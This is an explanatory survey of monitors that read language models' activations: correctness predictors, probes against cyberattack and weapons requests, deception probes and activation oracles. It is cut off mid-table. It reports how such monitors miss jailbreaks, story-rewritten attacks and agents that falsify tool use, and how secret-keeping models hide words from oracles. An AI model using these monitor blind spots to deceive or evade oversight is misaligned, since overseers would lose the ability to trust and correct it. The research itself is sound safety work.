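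If the true class has more than half of the probability, no other class can have more, so the answer must be right. If it has less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more than 1/K, so the answer must be wrong. With three classes, only values from 33% to 50% are ambiguous, and pictures 2 and 4 both fall in that range. Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong answers overlapped very little in the ambiguous range.

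Computing the true-class probability requires the correct answer, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate this probability. ConfidNet takes the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer, passes them through five layers of its own, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the true-class probability. For picture 3, an output of 0.80 would give a squared difference of (0.80 − 0.15)² = 0.42, while an output of 0.20 would give 0.0025.

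The gains were much smaller than the example might suggest. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921. With the threshold set to accept 95% of right answers, the share of wrong answers also accepted fell from 47.5% to 44.9%. On the other image sets, AUROC rose by less than 0.01. The true-class probability separates right answers from wrong ones so well largely because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer. To estimate it accurately without knowing that answer, a monitor would have to find signs of a cat in the same activations that led the classifier to answer "dog". Fleming and Daw's analysis of human confidence points to the same difficulty.

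The graded target itself helped a little. On a measure of how well the monitor picks out errors, ConfidNet scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10, against 48.0% for a version trained on plain right-or-wrong labels. Corbière and colleagues suspect that a graded target gives more information about each example, which is useful when the classifier makes few errors in training.

### Gnosis

A language model's answer may consist of thousands of text fragments, each with its own probability, so it has no single probability like an image classifier's. A wrong answer can be made of fragments that were all likely. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a monitor called Gnosis that takes in the model's internal activity from the whole answer and outputs one probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis adds about 5 million weights to models that have between 1.7 billion and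 20 billion, and leaves their original weights unchanged.

Gnosis takes as input attention maps and the hidden states of the final layer, which consist of a list of activations for each fragment of the question and answer. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, and each head sets how strongly the processing of each fragment draws on the fragments before it. An attention map is a table of these strengths for one head. For a text of 12,000 fragments, a single map has 144 million entries.

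Because answers differ in length, Gnosis first shrinks its inputs to a fixed size. It pools the sequence of hidden states down to 192 positions and each attention map down to a 256 by 256 grid, using one layer in every five. Two small networks, called encoders, then process these inputs. The hidden-state encoder detects patterns among neighbouring positions, then combines the whole sequence into one short list of numbers. The attention encoder processes each map as an image and also computes simple statistics, such as how widely attention spreads and how much of it goes to nearby fragments. It combines the results from all the heads and layers into another short list. A final network joins the two lists and outputs p, the probability that the answer is correct.

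Training minimises

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An output of 90% costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate monitor for each model, using its answers to about 14,000 competition mathematics problems, with two attempts at each, and 40,000 trivia questions. A program compared the answers with a key, so nobody had to label them by hand. For the largest model, the whole process took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

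On new competition problems, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. A reward model (a language model trained to score the quality of answers) with 8 billion parameters reached 0.90. A simple measure of Qwen3's uncertainty about each next fragment of text reached 0.79.

Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. The reward model has to read the answer again, which took 930 milliseconds when answers could run to 12,000 fragments and 2,465 when they could run to 24,000. But fast software for running language models often avoids storing the full attention maps that Gnosis uses, so a developer using Gnosis might have to slow down the monitored model.

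Ghasemabadi and Niu also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, to judge the answers from their text. The AUROC results for two of the monitored models were mixed:

| Monitored model | Subject | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Trivia | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Academic subjects | 0.74 | 0.67 |
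| gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Academic subjects | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gnosis lost clearly on the mathematics answers of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although its probabilities there were better calibrated than Gemini's. It also lost on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, by 0.87 to 0.90. Gnosis had an advantage in these comparisons because it was trained on thousands of marked answers from the model it was judging, and its rivals were not. On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis's lead over the reward model fell from 0.05 in mathematics to 0.04 in academic subjects, which Gnosis was not trained on.

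Ghasemabadi and Niu left out answers that never reached a valid conclusion. These made up 7% of Qwen3 1.7B's attempts at the mathematics problems and 36% of those by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Leaving them out may matter little in practice, because a program can detect a missing answer without a monitor, but the larger model's AUROC figures cover fewer than two thirds of its attempts.

Reading the whole answer seems to be important. A small network that read only the hidden state at the final answer reached 0.86 on Qwen3 1.7B's mathematics and 0.71 on its trivia, where Gnosis reached 0.87. Adding attention maps to hidden states raised the score in mathematics from 0.92 to 0.95, and attention alone also reached 0.92. In trivia, hidden states alone did as well as Gnosis, while attention alone reached only 0.78.

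*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, also found attention less informative than hidden states. A probe that used attention from all 32 layers had an AUROC of 0.725, while one that used a single hidden state reached 0.956. Attention maps may add the most in long chains of mathematical reasoning.

### Judging larger models

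A monitor that Ghasemabadi and Niu trained only on Qwen3 1.7B also worked on larger models from the same family. On the 4-billion-parameter version's mathematics answers, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the monitor trained on that model and 0.89 for the reward model. On the 8-billion-parameter version's trivia answers, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for that model's own monitor. Transfer worked best between models that wrote in a similar style, and less well between a model that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

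Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that errors have a similar internal structure in models of different sizes. A simpler explanation is that related models find the same questions hard, so a monitor that had learned to recognise hard questions would work on all of them. Activations do carry information about difficulty. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe used a model's activations at the end of a programming prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the code would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.881, against 0.657 for a prediction from the length of the prompt. With no code to check, the probe must have used information about the task and how well the model could handle it.

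Such predictions are harder when a model reasons at length before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict whether gpt-oss-20B, on its high reasoning setting, would succeed before it began responding. A linear probe scored only 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. A monitor that also reads the reasoning may therefore have more information than the difficulty of the question, but Gnosis's scores don't show how much of its success comes from the reasoning and how much from the difficulty.

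It also matters whose activations the monitor reads. Ghasemabadi and Niu describe the small model's monitor as a reward model for the larger ones. This could mean that the small model rereads a larger model's answer while Gnosis reads the small model's activations. If so, the result would show that a smaller related model can detect signs of error in the larger model's text, but it would show nothing about the larger model's activations. Separate experiments would be needed to test whether text alone would do as well.

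### New subjects

A developer can't collect marked answers for every subject users might ask about, so a monitor has to work on subjects outside its training. Gnosis's AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B fell from 0.95 in mathematics to 0.80 in academic subjects. Harder cases may explain some of this fall, because the simple uncertainty measure's AUROC also fell, from 0.79 to 0.73.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested the problem more widely by training over 2,000 monitors on internal features of two language models. They scored each monitor by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the monitor discarded answers in the best possible order, 0 means it did no better than a random order, and a negative score means it did worse. The table shows results for short answers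 by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The last column uses only the probability that the model gave to its whole answer, which requires no training.

| Training data | Monitor on middle layer | Monitor on final layer | Answer's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
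| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer monitor beat the model's probability for its own answer only when the monitor had trained on the same dataset. Of all the designs Stacey and colleagues tested on short answers, only one beat that probability on unfamiliar data, scoring 0.59 to 0.57 in the mildest test. Although models often give wrong answers a high probability, for short answers on a new subject this probability was more reliable than a monitor trained on something else. For long answers, the model's probability was useless, but most monitors also scored close to zero outside their training data.

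Monitors trained separately on each dataset still worked, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but the relation between activations and correctness had changed. Stacey and colleagues also tried a combined method that relies on the trained monitor for familiar inputs and shifts toward the answer's probability as inputs become less familiar. For short answers by Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57. They did not test Gnosis. It reads hidden states from the final layer, where their own monitors transferred worst, but it also draws on the whole answer, and their monitors transferred better when they averaged over the whole answer than when they read only its last fragment.

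*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports better results. Its probes trained on trivia and then judged answers from two other question-answering sets. They scored 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those sets, but 20 to 30 points above methods based on the model's probabilities. The new sets also had questions with short answers, so the change of subject was fairly small. Stacey and colleagues found poor transfer even after changes of that size. The two papers use different measures and probe designs, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

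A monitor that does transfer may be detecting the model's own opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two are hard to distinguish because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four language models questions about mathematics and films, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer, and tested the cases where the model's opinion and correctness conflict. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability to "Yes" when asked whether this is correct.

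Lu recorded activations at the end of each answer, before the model was asked for its opinion, and averaged them for four groups: right and endorsed (A), right but rejected (B), wrong but endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). Two directions in the activations then separate the possible signals:

opinion = ½ [(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness = ½ [(A − C) + (B − D)]

Lu calculated each direction by comparing groups of answers that differ in either correctness or the model's opinion and match in the other. An answer's score is how far its activations lie along a direction. Lu calculated the directions from one subject and applied them to answers in another subject where correctness and the model's opinion conflicted. In all four models, the opinion direction predicted better than chance which answers the model endorsed, whichever subject it was calculated from. The correctness direction ranked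 right answers above wrong ones less often than chance would. Even a direction calculated only from right and wrong labels, as an ordinary monitor would learn it, gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model endorsed than to right answers that it rejected.

Lu selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how common such conflicts are. Gnosis is also far more complex than a single direction and might learn to avoid this mistake. But a monitor that mainly tracked the model's opinion could still have a high AUROC, since that opinion is usually right, and it would miss the wrong answers that the model most confidently judged correct. To rule this out for Gnosis, researchers would have to score it separately on wrong answers that the monitored model judges correct.

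## Small classifiers that read a language model's activations

Lu scored each answer by how far its activations lie along a direction. A linear probe does the same calculation, but with a direction learned in training. Such a probe is much simpler than Gnosis and takes almost no extra computation to run, because the monitored model has already computed the probe's inputs. Google and Anthropic have built probes of this kind to detect when people try to get their language models to help with cyberattacks or weapons.

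### Activations, weights and a threshold

A language model processes text as fragments called tokens, and a probe turns one layer's activations for a token into a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a fixed number. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability.

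Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe for harmful requests has learned the weights w = (2, −1) and the bias b = −1. A token with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a score of 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. A token with activations (0.5, 1.5) gets 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, or 18%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe flags only the first token.

If each token is plotted as a point on a graph, the points that score exactly 0 form a straight line, and the probe flags every token on one side of it. Raising the threshold to 90% shifts the line without turning it, so the first token is no longer flagged. A real layer has thousands of activations, so the probe needs thousands of weights, but the arithmetic is the same. To find w and b, researchers run the model on labelled texts and adjust both until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

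*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study what each layer of an image classifier contributes. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of images. The error fell to about 77% halfway through the network and 31% at the last layer probed.

A layer can't add information about a picture that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that the layers instead rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Similarly, a printout of a photograph's bytes contains everything in the photograph, but someone who needs to know whether a lion is nearby can only use the picture.

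A successful probe shows that a layer holds some information in a form that a small classifier can read. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or even that the model learned to compute it. Alain and Bengio found that, on handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe on a language model gives one score per token, while a developer usually needs one verdict per request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways to combine the scores. The simplest is the mean. If s_j is the score of token j and the text has n tokens, then

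f = (1/n) Σ_j s_j

A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. The probe updates a running value m after each token, and the verdict depends on the highest value that m reaches:

m_j = α s_j + (1 − α) m_(j−1)

f = max_j m_j

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the newest token supplies half of the running value and the one before it a quarter.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which outputs a shorter list, y_j. One learned list of weights, q, then sets how much the token counts, and another, v, sets its score:

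f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h · y_j) ]

Each pair of q and v is called a head, numbered h, and the probe adds up the results of all its heads. Training can make different heads respond to different signs of misuse.

The fourth design, MultiMax, keeps only the highest score in each head and ignores every other token:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Twenty tokens of a text are part of a request for help with an attack and score 5 each, while every other token scores −2. The probe has one head and flags any text whose combined score is above 0. The attention formula gives each harmful token e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a harmless one.

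| Length of text | Mean | Highest moving average | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 1.50 | 5.00 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.86 | 5.00 | 3.26 | 5.00 |
| 900,000 tokens | −2.00 | 5.00 | −1.98 | 5.00 |

Averaging over tokens no longer detects the harmful passage once the text reaches 1,000 tokens. Attention weighting still detects it at that length, but at 900,000 tokens the harmless tokens outweigh the passage despite its extra weight. The maximum is the same at every length.

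Using the maximum score causes more false alarms as texts get longer. Suppose that one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, independently of the others. A text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of containing such a token, and a text of 900,000 tokens has a 99.99% chance.

### Detecting requests for help with cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from the everyday questions of programmers and security staff. The researchers trained the probes on activations from one layer halfway through the model, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all short prompts. They tested the probes on different kinds of prompts, including very long ones that combined a short request with entire codebases. The long harmless prompts averaged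 more than 900,000 tokens.

The table shows some of the results. The last column combines the errors from all the tests and counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
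| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention in short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, while the moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged many harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose for further work a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. Averaging reduces the effect of one stray token, and text outside the window cannot dilute a harmful passage.

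Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated about 2,500 designs. The two they picked for comparison both used a form of maximum. This supports their explanation of why attention fails, but the search's score included errors on long prompts, so it was bound to favour such designs.

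In the paper's results, one version of the window probe has a weighted error of 2.5%, against 2.0% for Flash. This contradicts the paper's claim that this version outperformed every language model in the comparison. The advantage of the probes is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A developer can get most of the benefit of both by using two thresholds, a low one (τ₁) and a high one (τ₂):

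- if f ≤ τ₁, the request counts as harmless
- if τ₁ < f < τ₂, a language model reads the request and decides
- if f ≥ τ₂, the request counts as harmful

If the thresholds corresponded to probabilities of 10% and 95%, for example, a request at 3% would go through, one at 98% would not, and one at 40% would go to Flash for a decision. Engineers call this a cascade.

In the best version, the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, and the combined system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right in clear cases that Flash gets wrong. Another setting also had a lower error than Flash, at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for the large saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

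Real use also differed from training in ways other than prompt length. The window probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several conversation turns, compared with 14% for Flash. The probe had only 41 such attacks to learn from, which may explain part of the gap. When a language model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Every monitor except one probe missed more than 1% of the requests disguised with published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. That probe also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

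Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only users' messages, not the model's replies, and did not test probes that read every layer. Google has nevertheless used the findings to build probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

### Reading every layer while the model writes

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probes, part of a defence against jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes read activations from every layer and keep scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer. Scoring the answer together with the request helps catch attackers who tell the model to use code words, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings.

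At each token, the probe joins the activations of all the layers into one list and takes a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation needed to monitor Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The training labels create a difficulty, because each one describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often opens with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would matter less, and they weighted the loss at each position t by

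weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z is the averaged score. Positions with high scores then dominate the loss.

Suppose an exchange has averaged scores of −4, −3 and 4 at three positions. The third position gets 99.9% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.02, while a plain average of the losses at the three positions would be 2.36 because the first two scores are low. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 4.01 instead of 1.36. Training therefore adds little penalty for low scores early in a harmful exchange but a large one for a high score in a harmless exchange, which suits a system where a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

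Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack such systems. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all the model's layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone or combining two separate language models. The two language models' rankings of the attacks agreed more with each other than with the probe's, so the probe and a language model could make up for some of each other's mistakes.

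The final system, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a cascade. Unlike the probe in the Gemini study, this one never blocks anything alone. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. The full system used 3.5% as much computing power as the company's previous defence.

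Human attackers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this their most robust system. But an earlier cascade without a probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate attackers would have found one or two in 198,000. This is thin evidence that the new system is more robust, though there is strong evidence that it needs less computation.

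### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to detect than a dangerous topic, because a false statement can be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a role-play. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed linear probes for deception in 2025. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes one of them, which needs no examples of lying. The researchers asked the model "Are you being deceptive?", recorded its activations for the answers "Yes" and "No", and used the difference between them as the probe's direction. The probe scores each token of a response and combines the scores. The researchers chose the direction's sign by experiment, and it was the reverse of what one would expect.

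In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, this probe scored from 0 to 0.96, depending on the kind of test. Another probe by the same researchers, based on role-play, scored from 0.39 to 0.94. A developer who saw only the highest scores would not have known how low they could fall on other tests.

A probe can learn accidental features of its training examples. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's honest and false answers about geography, science or history. The probe had an AUROC of 1 in every combination of training and test subject. However, the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

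*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with standard training on the Gemma 3 family failed when the style of the text changed, and that larger models seemed harder to monitor. Adding training examples in varied styles raised the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 for the models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the larger models' apparent disadvantage disappeared. This is good evidence that a linear probe can work on new styles of text, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect new kinds of deception.

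In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single probe can detect every type of deception. The best universal probe they found improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit, but tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type of deception in advance could reach it. The instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples explained about 71% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which types of deception worry them most and train a probe for each.

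Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss many cases when its threshold is set to allow few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether probes could detect agents that falsified something while using software tools. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 57% of the falsified runs at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and only 19% at a 1% rate. A broader detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 36% at the 2% rate.

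In this experiment, the researchers ran records of Gemini's behaviour through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations, not those of Gemini, which had done the falsifying. The signs of falsification must therefore have been in the records themselves, so the result doesn't show that a deceptive model's activations reveal its deception.

### Predicting how good a probe will be

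Whenever a company releases a new model, it has to train new probes, and it can't tell in advance how many labelled examples they will need. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) looked for a formula that would help by predicting a probe's error from the size of the model and the number of labelled examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

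Public datasets were unsuitable for this. On some of them, probes were almost perfect after 32 examples, which left little improvement to measure. Others ran out of examples while the probes were still improving. In many of the datasets, the words alone were enough to predict the label. For example, if harmful requests tend to contain "steal" and harmless ones don't, a probe only has to detect that word, which a small model represents about as well as a large one.

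Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million examples. The two texts in a pair differ only in the part that decides the label. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false partner ends with "United States Marine Corps". That ending is true of someone else, so it isn't suspicious in itself. In another pair, someone asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Because the two texts are nearly identical, a probe gains little from topic, length or style.

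Some clues remained in the datasets. Claude wrote the pairs in the dataset of harmful requests, and the word "never" tended to appear in the harmful text. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful text initially outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless text by 13,896. Wu and Wei edited some of the pairs, which reduced the difference to 7,377. In the factual dataset, a classifier could also judge many statements about people's given names from spelling alone.

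For the factual dataset, an all-layer probe of Anthropic's type and the Qwen2.5 family of models, the lowest error that a probe can reach is

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size of the model lowers this floor by about 14%. A likely reason is that a probe can only separate true statements from false ones if the model knows the facts, and larger models know more of them.

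With D labelled examples, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

with B = 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe still has to cover. It is 1 with no labels and shrinks toward 0 as labels are added, sooner for larger models.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098, which is 0.402 below the error from guessing. With 1,000 labels, the fraction of that gap remaining is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65) = 0.56, so the error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 = 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.013 and the error to 0.10, which raises the probe's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90. Another 900,000 labels would lower the error by less than 0.005, so any substantial improvement would have to come from a larger model.

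The formula was off by 0.03 on average across the Qwen2.5 measurements, and by 0.115 at worst. Its constants also differ for each model family and task. Doubling model size multiplied the floor by 0.76 in one family but by 0.93 in another. A developer would have to train probes on several smaller models in a family before predicting the error for the next one. Predictions made this way were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

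Wu and Wei fitted the laws mainly to models that had not yet been trained as assistants. A smaller test on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 showed a similar pattern with somewhat lower errors. The laws predict AUROC, which is a poor guide to how many cases a probe will catch at the strict thresholds in *AgentDecept*.

The laws can also help a developer choose between designs. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe that reads one layer at the last token has 3,584 weights, while the all-layer probe has 100,352 and needs more labeled examples to train. Wu and Wei used results on smaller models to predict that the single-layer probe would be better on a 32-billion-parameter model with up to about 9,300 examples; the measured figure was 9,100.

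## Networks that describe another network's activations in words

Developers have to decide what a probe should detect before they train it. That works for cyberattacks and weapons, which they already know they want to catch, but not for behaviour nobody expected. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. A probe's yes-or-no score could have helped explain this only if developers had already guessed the cause and trained the probe to detect it.

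A monitor that describes activations in words might point to a cause that nobody had guessed. In 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE inserted activations into a language model that had no special training for the task and prompted it to describe them, while Meta-Models and LatentQA trained a model for the task. LatentQA gave the monitored model a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and trained a second model to answer questions about the instruction from the activations alone. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) object that researchers had trained and tested such models only on narrow tasks.

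### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen and colleagues designed their activation oracles to answer any question about a model's activations, and trained each one with a LoRA adapter. To use an oracle, researchers run the monitored model on a text and record its activations at one layer for one or more tokens. They then write a separate prompt for the oracle, containing the layer number, a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded token, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

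After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

h is the oracle's list of activations at a placeholder, v is the list from the monitored model, and the double bars stand for a list's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (80, 60), its length is 100, and dividing v by 100 gives (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying that by 5 gives (4, 3), and adding h gives h′, which is (7, 7). The oracle receives the direction of v at a scale it can handle, whichever layer v comes from, but it never receives the monitored model's text.

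The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. The LatentQA data supplies questions about hidden instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Seven older datasets supply yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. For the remaining examples, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. These examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

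Training took 10 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on newer H200 chips for a model with 70 billion.

### Reading out a secret

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about one word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word from the activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received extra instructions in encoded form and followed them without revealing them. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with secrets.

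At 21% accuracy, about four in five answers are wrong, and nothing distinguishes the right ones. An investigator could treat each answer as a lead to check but not as a finding. Asking again with different prompts helps only if the right word comes up more often than any single wrong word. In later experiments, accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words. The gain on encoded instructions is modest, and on one of the three kinds of secret, a method without access to activations did better than the oracle.

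An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the words near the recorded activations and working out the answer from those words alone, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. The hidden-word test rules this out because the word never appears in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that the LatentQA data encourages text inversion, and perhaps guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answers to its questions. For the paper's new training set, another language model splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should not be clear from the text of the first part but could plausibly be found in its activations.

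### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will investigate can make it less accurate. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to each hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. An oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same secret named it in only 35%.

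The oracles that failed wrote something other than the hidden word, but a linear probe on their late layers could identify it far more often than chance. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 made the hidden word more probable again. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the secret because the secret left a trace in all the training activations but none of the training answers depended on it. The figures come from copies that gave hints and had been trained only on the word game. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse, and the differences were smaller. The result is still a warning for auditors, because a model with a hidden goal may have no earlier version without that goal to train an oracle on.

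### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle gives an answer even when it has little evidence for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to assign a confidence level to an answer, using 20 hidden words and 6,000 questions for each of four oracles.

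The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another is to ask the original question 20 times with some randomness and count how often the most common answer comes up. A third, forced choice, is to give the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compare the probability it assigns to each. The last three columns give the AUROC of each confidence score.

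| Oracle for | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
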